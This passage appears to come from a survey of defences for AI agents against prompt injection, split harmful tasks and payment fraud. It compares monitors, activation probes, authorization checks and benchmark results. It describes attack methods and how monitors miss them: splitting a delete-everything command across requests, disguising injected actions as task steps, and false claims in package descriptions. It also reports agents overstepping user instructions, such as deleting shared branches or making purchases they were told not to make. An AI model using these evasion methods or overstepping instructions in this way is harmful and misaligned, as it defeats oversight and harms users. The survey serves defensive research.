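Half of the trajectories are unethical, so a monitor that flagged everything would have *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, for a score of 0.667. The smallest model in the test, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, presumably because it flagged everything or nearly everything. GPT-4o scored lower, at 0.613, but may have been a more useful monitor than one that flags everything.

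GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 and a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.774. Three guard models, which specialise in recognising harmful content, scored between 0.18 and 0.26. People scored 0.907, though the researchers had removed annotators who scored below 0.3. When the researchers assumed that 8% of trajectories were unethical, GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical cases. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two-thirds of its alarms were false.

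When the Qwen3 models failed, their written reasoning mostly showed that they had either judged steps in isolation or accepted a procedure because it looked official. A fraudster could exploit the second weakness with an invoice that refers to a plausible approval process. However, the agents in the benchmark pursue a bad aim over several steps, whereas a deceived agent takes the same steps before paying a fraudster as it would before paying the merchant.

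### Harmful jobs split into harmless requests

Malicious users can hide a harmful task by giving it to an agent in pieces. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes 253 harmful tasks that a language model split into three to nine requests each, six on average. The method aims to keep any single request from containing both the capability and the specific details that make the task harmful. To check this, the researchers showed three guard models each request on its own.

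Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*. A user asks an agent for a small function that returns the text of a deletion command, then for another that returns the location of the computer's entire file system. The user then asks the agent to run the two results together, which would delete everything. This last request mentions neither the command nor the location, so a monitor has to read the earlier requests to recognize the danger.

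Their defence, ReDiR, steers the agent instead of raising an alarm. Before each action, an added component compresses the conversation so far into eight vectors and feeds them into the agent's model. The researchers stated each harmful goal openly and recorded how the same model refused. They then trained the component to produce that refusal when the goal was spread over several requests.

ReDiR was trained on 55 file-system tasks and tested on 295 tasks with other tools. It was also tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, Slack and travel tasks in which material the agent reads contains injected instructions. The comparison included MAGE, in which a separate model keeps notes on possible risks and judges each action before it runs. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

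| Test and agent model | No defence | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| Malicious user, Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Malicious user, Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 33.6% | 6.8% |
| Deceived agent, Qwen3.5-9B | 20.7% | 1.2% | 13.1% |
| Deceived agent, Ministral-3-8B | 17.1% | 1.1% | 11.8% |
| Deceived agent, Gemma-4-E4B | 4.1% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

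ReDiR was far better than MAGE against malicious users but far worse at protecting deceived agents. This is probably because ReDiR learned to recognise requests that together serve a harmful goal, while the user's requests in AgentDojo serve an innocent one. With MAGE, the Qwen agent completed fewer of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks (69.1%) than with no defence (83.5%) or with ReDiR (88.7%).

In a separate test, ReDiR refused no harmless tasks, but with only 50 tasks, its true false-alarm rate on such tasks could still be as high as 6%. Putting up to eight harmless requests before the harmful one did not consistently weaken ReDiR, but Dai and colleagues didn't test more determined attempts to evade it.

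### When an alarm is useful

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, combined split tasks and prompt injection in one test of about 6,200 traces. They also measured when each alarm came, and marked a harm window in every harmful trace. The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. At message 25 of one trace, the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker. An alarm at message 1 would have no basis in the agent's behaviour, and one at message 71 would be too late.

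The median window was 10 messages for split tasks and 2 for prompt injection. A monitor therefore has several chances to stop a split task before the harm is complete, but with an injection it usually has to catch the agent's decision to obey or the tool call that follows.

The researchers measured overall performance by AUC, the probability that a random harmful trace gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on injections. But on split tasks, all 17 monitor versions were poor at raising an alarm inside the window, so the high AUC overstates how much harm they would prevent.

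Monitors that judged the content of the conversation fell to 0.52 on injections, partly because the test's harmless traces contain the same injected instruction, which the agent refuses. A monitor that reads only incoming text therefore has almost nothing to distinguish harmless traces from harmful ones. For the same reason, the 0.99 measures how well a monitor can tell obedience from refusal, not whether it can tell a false invoice from a true one.

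### Detectors that read activations

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, built a detector called TACIT from linear probes. It runs an agent's completed trajectory through a separate, unmodified language model and reads that model's activations, not the agent's. They tested it on six datasets with a total of 9,487 trajectories, covering malicious requests, careless mistakes and prompt injections.

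The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless trajectories, given here out of 100. TACIT averaged 80.7 with a single probe and 86.2 when it combined several layers. The best guard model averaged 62.3, or 65.5 after the researchers adjusted its threshold for each collection. But TACIT had trained on other trajectories from the same six collections. When the researchers left a collection out of training and tested on it, TACIT's best version averaged 65.7, against 61.1 for the guard model.

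The results for deceived agents come from AgentDojo runs, which count as unsafe if the agent carried out the injected task. TACIT scored between 65 and 77 when trained on similar runs, and between 45 and 59 when not. Some versions trained without examples of deceived agents did no better than a detector that always answered "safe", which would score about 45 because only 369 of the 2,075 runs were unsafe.

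Another of their experiments suggests why. It used pairs of trajectories to isolate two kinds of risk: openly harmful content, and tool use that is unsafe only in context. The activations that separated harmful from harmless cases were almost unrelated for the two kinds. In one collection, after the researchers removed what the two had in common, probes for one kind did worse than chance on the other. A detector trained on malicious requests may therefore be little help in detecting agents that follow a harmful instruction for innocent reasons.

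Probes can also reach high scores through shortcuts, as SafetyDrift's monitor apparently did by using task categories. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains probes on the agent's activations to detect when it has just read an injected instruction. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) retested this method on six open models in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. In the usual evaluation, the harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked runs, so they also differ from the injected examples in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read. A simple classifier that used only those two facts scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the same scale as AUC.

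Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the injection. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices in the attack's format and 90% of ordinary instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

Adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data cut these rates to 17%, 11% and 33% in applications the probe had trained on. With a stricter threshold, the new probes still flagged a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and 82% in new applications. So activations contain useful evidence of an injection, but probes use it less well than the usual evaluation suggests. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports a probe that caught 97.4% of hijacked agents at a 5% false-alarm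 rate. A firm should find out how such a probe performs on clean twins before relying on that figure.

These probes also look for instructions to do something the agent's user didn't request, so a visible note with new bank details might not count as an injection.

### Finding a deceived agent in the log

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small detector specifically on deceived agents. The detector reads a finished log and labels each step as harmless, the point where an injection arrived, an action that served the attacker, or an injection that the agent resisted. Besides reading the text of each step, it checks whether the agent used an email or web address from outside the user's known contacts and organisation.

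On 1,722 test trajectories, the detector found 763 of 775 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 947 trajectories. A simpler classifier, which counted features such as suspicious words and outside addresses, did well only when the attack took over the rest of the task.

| What the deceived agent did | Simple classifier | Sequence detector |
|---|---|---|
| Served the attacker from then on | 90.2% | 99.8% |
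| Served the attacker for one or two steps, then recovered | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Continued its task and obeyed later | 17.1% | 93.2% |

This is some of the best evidence that reading steps in order helps to detect deceived agents, but the data make the task easier than it would be in practice. One language model wrote all the trajectories, which have at most 11 steps. Each takes place in an invented organisation, and some organisations appear mostly in attacks. Knowing only the organisation is enough to classify 86.9% of trajectories correctly, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the more common answer. Knowing the organisation can't explain how the detector located the step where the injection arrived in 98.7% of attacks, but it may have raised the overall detection rate.

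In 11 of the detector's 12 misses, the harmful action was an ordinary internal operation, such as freezing a card or moving an email to a folder. Errors in the data may be partly to blame, because in nine of the misses the step labelled as the injection contained no readable instruction. The £640 payment would be similarly hard to detect because it goes to a supplier the firm knows, and the detector's address checks don't cover bank account numbers.

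### Deceptions that take one ordinary action

Whether a sequence of actions helps a monitor depends on how the deception works.

| Deception | Harmful actions | What the sequence may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A user splits up a harmful job | Several | The requests add up to a harmful goal |
| An injection gives the agent a new task | One or more | The agent reads an outside instruction, then leaves the user's task |
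| A fake shop takes an order | One purchase | Warning signs on the pages the agent opened |
| An invoice gives false bank details | One payment | The account number came from the invoice |
| A false supplier bills the firm every month | Many payments | Every payment goes back to one unverified email |

In the first two rows, the agent's behaviour eventually departs from what an honest user would want or from what the user asked for. A fake shop or a false invoice may cause no such departure, because buying the goods or paying the supplier is the task. The harm takes only one action, which looks the same as the honest version. Payment patterns, such as a large sum split into small ones, can still reveal fraud, but they can't help when the only payment is a single £640 transfer.

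Even then, the record can show where the account number came from, but tracing a source is a different skill from noticing that an agent's behaviour has drifted. Tracing also differs from detecting the violations in Pandey and colleagues' proof, which appear only when a monitor compares separate runs.

None of these tests pairs a false change of bank details with an honest one worded almost identically, so none measures how well a monitor can tell the two apart.

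## Tests of monitors that compare actions with what the user wanted

A monitor can compare the effect of an action with what the user wanted, instead of searching for bad motives. A deceived agent has no bad motives to find because it is trying to do its job, and the same is true of an agent that goes too far in trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Anthropic notes that such behaviour is hard to catch because it involves no hostile reasoning.

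Users rarely state everything they want, so a monitor has to work out the rest. Another user told Claude Code to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The owner in the invoice example never wrote that the money had to reach the merchant.

### Asking whether an action serves the task

The simplest method is to show a language model the user's request and the proposed action, and ask whether they match. *AgentVisor* (2026) divides this into three checks: whether the tool is appropriate, whether the call's apparent goal fits the request or a legitimate step towards it, and whether the details match what the user specified. The last check is for attacks that keep the right tool but change a detail, such as the recipient of an email.

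An action can be relevant to a task without being authorized. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that records audio in the user's home. The recording might reveal useful ingredients, but a user who asks for recipes hasn't given the assistant permission to record.

The £640 payment would probably pass all three checks. The owner never specified an account number, so the last check has nothing to compare the new number with. A judge that reads the invoice may detect an instruction in white text, but a visible sentence giving new bank details looks routine.

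*AttriGuard* (2026) compares the agent's action with those of a shadow agent that works from a weakened version of the outside material. The judge is instructed to treat anything the shadow agent did as harmless. If the firm's ledger holds the merchant's old account number, a shadow agent that ignores the hidden instruction will pay the old account, and the mismatch will expose the fraud. But if the only account number is on the invoice, both agents may pay the fraudster, and the judge will approve the payment.

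### Tracking where an instruction came from

Source tracking puts less weight on what an action means and more on where it came from. Surapani and colleagues argue that at every tool call, software should consider who delegated the authority together with whether the content that prompted the action is entitled to use that authority.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes software that attaches a label to data when a tool reads it. The label follows the data into the agent's messages, its next action and the details of that action, and the software checks the labels before each tool call. Nobody can trace exactly how a language model uses each part of its input, so the software applies all the input's labels to everything the model produces.

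*Flowsh* (2026) sets out two basic rules. The integrity rule permits an action only if the model decided on it using trusted sources alone. The confidentiality rule permits data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The integrity rule would stop the £640 payment along with payment of every other emailed invoice, as would the rule David C relays about lowering a model's privileges.

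Designers have tried to make source tracking less restrictive. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a pattern that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the work. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that some systems do this by replacing the data with variables that software can track. The planning model could then order a payment of "the amount on the invoice" to "the account on the invoice" without reading either. A hidden command to email the firm's files to a stranger would never reach the planner, but if the account number on the invoice were a fraudster's, the payment would still go to that account.

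A more useful approach sets separate rules for each detail of an action. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, describe a defence called PACT that lets a web page supply the text of an email but never its recipient. The timber firm could let an invoice set the amount of a payment but require the account number to come from the ledger. This would stop the payment whether the fraudster used a hidden instruction or a visible lie, but somebody would have to verify and enter each new account.

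### Rules fixed before the agent reads anything

A language model can also write the rules for a task in advance. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents a defence called AuthGraph, in which a planning model receives only the user's request and a list of tools. It lists the tool calls it expects and where each sensitive detail may come from. The planning model hasn't read any emails or web pages, so an attacker can't influence this plan.

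In one example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, but an attacker has planted a false flight code, EVIL-123, in a hotel listing. The plan requires flight codes to come from the flight search. Without needing to infer the attacker's goal, a checker looks for EVIL-123 in the search results, finds only two genuine codes, and blocks the booking.

The planner can't fully plan some tasks in advance, such as answering whichever emails are urgent. For a task like this, it can add steps after seeing the emails, but only with tools it approved at the start.

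Whether AuthGraph catches the £640 payment depends on which source the plan specifies for the account number. If the plan specifies the ledger, the checker will block the fraudster's number. If it specifies the invoice, which is a natural reading of "pay invoices", the checker will find the number there and allow the payment.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AuthGraph misses attacks on the source the plan trusts. In one of their tests, about 40% of the tasks explicitly told the agent to rely on outside content. They excluded two missed attacks on trusted sources from their results, arguing that the user had chosen to trust a source that turned out to be compromised. That argument may be reasonable in a theory of access control, but it doesn't help an owner who has lost £640. The paper also points out that AuthGraph can't tell the honest and attacked runs apart because both use the same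 tools and sources, which is a version of the two-worlds argument.

A person can write the rules instead. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three frameworks for building agents: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a call, such as an account number, are authorised before the call runs.

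Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the problem with a simulated call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried out the call, but a control called ScopeGate refused it because the new account wasn't on the operator's list of verified accounts. In separate trials with a message that resembled a routine finance update, two inexpensive models attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten of their runs, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt.

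Of the tests of this approach, these results are the closest to the timber merchant's case. ScopeGate would block the £640 payment however the fraudster had persuaded the agent to make it. It would also block payments to a legitimate new account that nobody had added to the list. The list works only if no entry comes from a language model's output, directly or indirectly.

ScopeGate also stopped all 48 disguised or malformed calls in a fixed test, although an earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that the spending limit did not catch. An attacking model then made 29 unauthorised attempts over 40 rounds, and all of them failed even though it was told the reason for each refusal. In another test, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls, but ten calls are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 26%.

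### Signed records of what the user approved

The firm, its agent's provider, the retailer and the payment service may each hold only part of the evidence about a purchase. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer may have relied on an access token that the user approved weeks earlier.

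Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses this with signed records called mandates. Fortune explains how a full chain of evidence could work. The agent's provider would turn the user's request into limits that other systems can enforce, such as "no purchase", and the user would approve those limits before the agent starts. The provider would then sign a record linking the user's account, the agent and the task, which the other companies could check before they act.

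The result for the invoice depends on what the owner approved. A mandate to pay suppliers up to £1,000 covers the fraudulent payment, but if the mandate names the merchant's existing account, the payment service could refuse to pay a different one. If the agent then asks the owner to approve the new account, an owner who believes the email may sign a mandate for it.

The signature, like the approval app that Breckenridge and colleagues built, would prove that the owner approved the payment, but not who owned the account. Louck and colleagues similarly point out that, under the protocol, a false claim can influence a purchase while the signed record remains consistent. The limits in the mandate would still cap the loss.

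### How much useful work the defences prevent

Many of these defences performed well on the simulated tasks in AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo's tasks make rules fixed in advance look better than they are. Only 6 of the 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. For example, to pay a bill in a named file, an agent reads the file and sends the money, so a defence can hold it to those two steps.

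Their alternative, also called AgentDyn, has 60 tasks that average seven steps and always require new planning. The agent also has to follow some helpful outside instructions, such as a message on a checkout page telling it to log in. Wang and colleagues tested several defences on both sets of tasks, using agents built on GPT-4o. Completed tasks here are those the agent finished when nobody was attacking it.

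| Defence | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDojo: completed tasks | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDyn: completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% |
| DRIFT | 2% | 70% | 1% | 30% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

CaMeL converts the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads outside material. On AgentDyn, it stopped every attack, but the agent finished none of the tasks. Li and colleagues got the same result with four models. Progent updates the agent's permissions during the task, but with many tools available, its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT allows some changes to its original plan but still depends heavily on it.

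AuthGraph kept much more of the agent's usefulness, but its designers ran this comparison and excluded two misses from it. Under attack on AgentDyn, agents completed 47% of their tasks with AuthGraph and 55% without any defense. Removing AuthGraph's check on the source of each detail raised the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 1% to 18%.

The AgentDyn results may understate how useful some defences would be in an office, because Li and colleagues instructed the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. A firm could let its agent refer a doubtful payment to the owner, which would be slower but might still get the invoice paid.

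### StepGuard's paired examples

*StepGuard* uses a small language model to check each action before it runs. To train it, the researchers generated groups of similar trajectories. In one version, the agent takes a harmful step. The others are identical up to that step, where the agent instead refuses or finds a safe alternative. A separate example uses the same tools for harmless work, so the monitor doesn't learn to treat every use of a payment tool as dangerous.

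With an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B, StepGuard cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On AgentDyn, it cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 9.3%, while the task completion rate fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. StepGuard balanced blocking attacks and completing tasks better than most defences with fixed rules, but it let through more attacks on the open-ended tasks.

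The researchers also inspected by hand 100 trajectories from an independent dataset. StepGuard detected 88% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 24% of the safe ones. Half of the safe trajectories contained an attack that the agent had resisted, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary work could be lower. Even so, the AgentDojo results don't establish that a firm would see few false alarms.

StepGuard learns from pairs in which the agent has read the same material but takes different actions. In the invoice example, the agent reads the same material and takes the same action whether or not the account is genuine, so more such pairs would not teach the monitor to tell the two cases apart. About 6.5% of the generated examples involved unreliable information, which might make StepGuard more cautious about claims like the invoice's, but caution alone would also affect honest suppliers.

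### Automated approval in Claude Code

Two widely used coding agents now have monitors that approve actions in place of the user. The monitors' published error rates are valuable because some come from real work, though each company was testing its own product.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could mislead the classifier. It also removes tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive. A separate detector scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

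This arrangement works when the action itself is clearly outside the request. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to post the user's passwords to a website, the classifier can block the post without reading the file. But Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up or invented it, and the classifier can't distinguish the two.

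A classifier of this design would receive the owner's standing instruction and the £640 payment to an unfamiliar account, but not the timber merchant's invoice, so its input would be the same whether the change of bank was honest or fraudulent. Anthropic's rules treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a classifier that applied them strictly would block both the honest payment and the fraudulent one. It would allow both if it accepted the standing instruction as consent.

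The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, and a slower review of the blocked actions reduced this to 0.4%. The review also let more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the final miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside, the two stages together missed 5.7%.

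In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic couldn't fix the problem by changing the classifier's instructions without making something else worse.

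A false-alarm rate of 0.4% is more tolerable here than at a bank that monitors hundreds of millions of payments a month, where it would be far too high. A wrongly blocked agent usually tries another route, so the user may lose only a little time. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. Without such a limit, a hijacked agent could keep trying until the classifier allowed a harmful action.

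The miss rate appears to depend heavily on how ambiguous the user's permission is. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside experiment that deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together. It reports that auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode never sends to its classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% among the unauthorised actions it does send. These figures deserve caution because they are second-hand and another Claude model did the initial labelling, but they suggest that a miss rate from ordinary work may not hold when instructions are unclear.

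### Later tests and OpenAI's reviewer

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a controlled study, while paid testers who approved commands themselves blocked 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also created attacks to find auto mode's weaknesses. After Anthropic made improvements, auto mode missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%.

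Anthropic achieved this mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether the agent was about to publish code to a public or private location. The software checks the type of location before the action runs instead of relying on the agent's description.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helped, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review reduced the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%, which is clearer evidence that reviewing actions can add protection.

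That reviewer is part of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex normally works in a restricted environment and that the reviewer, a second agent, checks requests to act outside it. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven.

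The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved. It rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, and 99.3% of those in which an injected instruction told the agent to run malicious code, reveal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues still found ways to mislead it and do not expect this kind of monitor to provide guarantees. Defences often do worse against attackers who adapt to them than published tests suggest.

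According to OpenAI, the reviewer also receives relevant tool results, unlike Anthropic's classifier. It can look up missing information too, but rarely does. For a payment monitor, checking a supplier's account in the ledger could matter more than seeing the invoice.

### Instructions the user never gave

The approach is most convincing when an attacker wants something unrelated to the task. In one of the AuthGraph tests, a user asks an agent to buy a smart watch, and a product review contains an instruction to change the user's account password. Buying a watch doesn't require a new password, so the monitor can block the change without knowing who wrote the review or why. The attacker can reword the instruction or repeat it on several pages, but the agent would still have to call a tool that isn't needed to buy a watch.

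Attackers can make a harmful action look like part of the user's task. Mellafe Zuvic compared crude injected instructions with ones that presented the same action as necessary for the task. Mistral Large attempted the action in 3% of trials with the crude instructions and 46% with the others, while GLM-4.7 went from 28% to 100%. The second kind of instruction may also be harder to recognise for a monitor that checks whether an action serves the task.

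### False facts inside a legitimate task

An attacker may not need to give the agent any instructions. Louck and colleagues tested agents that had to choose between two software packages. The publisher of one, poolwarden, falsely claimed in the package description that the other, connreef, was no longer actively developed. The agents had permission to install either package, and the false claim made poolwarden look like the better choice.

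In 72 pairs of packages, a false claim of this kind led the agent to choose the attacker's package every time. Across 13 other agents, the attack succeeded in 51% of decisions, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to almost 100%. Labelling the statement as the publisher's own claim made no difference in the main test. The agent repeated the label but still relied on the claim.

Louck and colleagues also examined the designs of 12 published defences and concluded that none would distinguish the false claim from ordinary marketing. A check on the source shows a legitimate publisher using the normal channel. A check on influence shows that a package description affected the agent's choice, as descriptions are meant to. A check on the user's goal shows that the agent installed a suitable type of package, as the user asked. These results are all correct, but none of the checks tests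 whether the claim is true.

Their proposed solution doesn't test that either. It checks whether a publisher has standing, or the right to speak about the subject of a claim. For example, poolwarden's publisher has standing to describe poolwarden, but not to declare that somebody else's package is finished. Software can often check this against the registry's ownership records. When Louck and colleagues used the check to choose which descriptions to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. The check can't stop publishers from lying about their own products.

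That exception matters for the invoice because a merchant is entitled to state its own bank details. The check would therefore help only if it could establish that the email wasn't from the merchant. It can't do that if the fraudster has broken into the merchant's mailbox, because the email then comes from the merchant's real address.

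## Fraud detection measured on agents' own payments

A seller can cheat an agent without impersonating anyone. For example, a data provider could list a report at one cent, charge the agent 1.3 cents and deliver the report. An identity check would not catch this, because the seller's name and account are genuine. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) presents a test of fraud detection covering twenty kinds of fraud, six of which involve a genuine seller. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, which runs a payment service for agents, and modelled the test on that service's records.

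Agents on the service pay through x402, a protocol in which a website answers a request with a price, the agent pays in digital dollars, and the website delivers. Nobody can reverse a payment once it settles. The median payment is $0.007.

### Five levels of observation

The benchmark divides the evidence of fraud into five levels.

| Level | What one payment may reveal | What a history adds |
|---|---|---|
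| The agent | Injected instructions, stated intentions | Repeated plans to get round limits |
| The payment request | Amount, payee, type of purchase | Speed of spending, rising amounts |
| The settlement | Whether the payment went through | Failure rates |
| The seller | Whether the price and account are the expected ones | Price changes, reliability |
| The user | Whether the user authorised this action | Spending by all the user's agents |

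No single party observes all five levels, and a detector at one level can catch only fraud that leaves evidence there. If somebody swaps the payee's address after the agent has decided to pay, the agent's reasoning contains no trace of the swap. A judge that reads only the reasoning will miss every such case, so Srivastava and Paul record its result as "not applicable" instead of zero. One fraud is invisible at all five levels because the seller charges the full price and delivers a cheaper version of the service. Srivastava and Paul kept it as a control, since a detector that seemed to catch it would probably be responding to something other than fraud.

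### What the detectors caught

Srivastava and Paul generated sessions in which an agent makes a series of payments and gives its reasons. They set the alarm thresholds using clean sessions alone, aiming to send no more than 10% to a reviewer and to block about 1%. They applied the 10% limit to the detectors' combined score, because seven detectors that each flagged 10% would together have flagged 47%.

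The system flagged 6.5% of 1,821 new clean sessions and blocked 0.9%. In two repeats with different agents and traffic, it flagged 7.6% and 7.2%. The table gives the share of fraudulent sessions the system flagged.

| Family | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Broken rules | Payment over the limit 90%; too many payments too fast 11%; wrong type of purchase 3%; substituted payee 6%; reused payment identifier 96%; false identity 100% |
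| Evasion | Spending that creeps upward 89%; payments split to avoid a limit 53%; rotating payees 0%; "service laundering" 6% |
| Genuine seller takes too much | Overcharging 3%; charging some buyers more 6%; invented fees 0%; fees added step by step 43%; charging again on retries 100%; cheaper service than promised 4% |
| The agent | Obeying an injected instruction 38%; planning to evade controls 72%; intention that doesn't match the payment 59%; poisoned tool description 35% |

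Eight of the twenty kinds were no more likely to raise an alarm than a clean session. One of the eight was the substituted payee, the kind closest to the timber merchant's invoice.

Overcharging is hard to detect because prices also change in honest sales. In the clean sessions, 14.6% of purchases cost at least 15% more than the seller had quoted, and 4.8% cost at least 45% more. The simulated overcharges ranged from 15% to 70%, but the system tolerated increases of up to 45% because of the review limit. It caught only one case in 36. The tolerance can't fully explain this, because nearly half the overcharges would exceed 45% if they were spread evenly over the range. The alarm depended on a combined score, so one high price may not have been enough to trigger it.

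The system caught gradual increases in spending much more often because it compared each payment with that agent's own past spending. But a patient seller can slowly change what looks normal, much as a victim's monthly payments to a romance fraudster come to look routine. The simulated sellers followed fixed patterns and did not slow down to avoid detection.

The two perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Catching a false identity only required checking whether two names matched. The detector for repeat charges also fired in 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent had paid twice by accident, so it detects double payment rather than fraud, although stopping accidental double payments still saves money.

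If fraud were as rare as it is among British bank transfers, a system that caught 90% of it with a false-alarm rate of 6.5% would still raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each correct one.

Gordon's *acb-guard-session-graph-rf* reports much better results on an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 15 attacks. The company's full system had an F1 score of 0.93 and no false alarms. In one of those attacks, an agent looked up 15 services before making a single payment, while a normal agent looked up about one. In the later benchmark, each kind of fraud had to overlap with ordinary behaviour, which probably explains much of the difference.

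### Judging the reasoning without the payment

Srivastava and Paul also tested judges that read only the agent's reasoning. The widely used security scanner garak detected none of the four kinds of fraud in the agent family. It detected a standard attempt to make a model ignore its restrictions, but not a plan to split a payment into three to stay under a limit.

A language model judge did better on evasion plans, catching 53%, but it caught only 5% of mismatches between the agent's stated intention and its payment. For example, an agent might write that it is buying weather data and then pay for something else. The stated purpose looks harmless, and the contradiction appears only in the payment data, which the judge didn't have. The judge also flagged 13.3% of harmless reasoning, so it was less likely to flag a mismatch than harmless reasoning.

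The full system flagged 59% of the mismatches, but this is weak evidence that it compared intentions with payments. Its reasoning detectors alone flagged 52%, and its payment detectors 13%. The reasoning detectors may have recognised particular wording, since the benchmark's 758 pieces of reasoning contain only 51 different texts.

Even a perfect comparison would miss the £640 invoice, because the deceived agent pays exactly the account it intends to pay.

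### When a human review pays for itself

Srivastava and Paul assume that it costs $1 for a person to review a flagged payment. That is 143 times the median payment of $0.007, so reviewing a payment of that size would lose money even if every alarm were real. Running their system on the test traffic cost more than $130, mostly for reviews, to protect about $18 of payments. At ten cents per review, the total cost still exceeded the value of the payments.

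*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports very small payments. The 11.64 million x402 payments it covers over 30 days averaged $0.055, so a $1 review would cost about 18 times the average payment.

Srivastava and Paul conclude that people should review an agent once enough evidence has built up, rather than review each payment. A review pays for itself if it stops the agent from being cheated on 143 more payments of $0.007 each. If only one alarm in six is real, the one useful review has to prevent about 860 such losses to cover the cost of all six.

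They put the break-even point at a median payment of about $0.05. However, they define break-even as the point where reviews and missed fraud together cost as much as all the payments are worth, and few firms would accept that. A stricter test is whether a review saves more than it costs:

payment × share of reviewed payments that are fraudulent > cost of a review

This assumes that the review always stops the fraud and that the firm would otherwise lose the whole payment. Suppose a five-minute call to a supplier costs the firm £2.

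| Payment | Cost of a review | Share that must be fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.007 | $1 | Can't pay for itself |
| $0.055 | $1 | Can't pay for itself |
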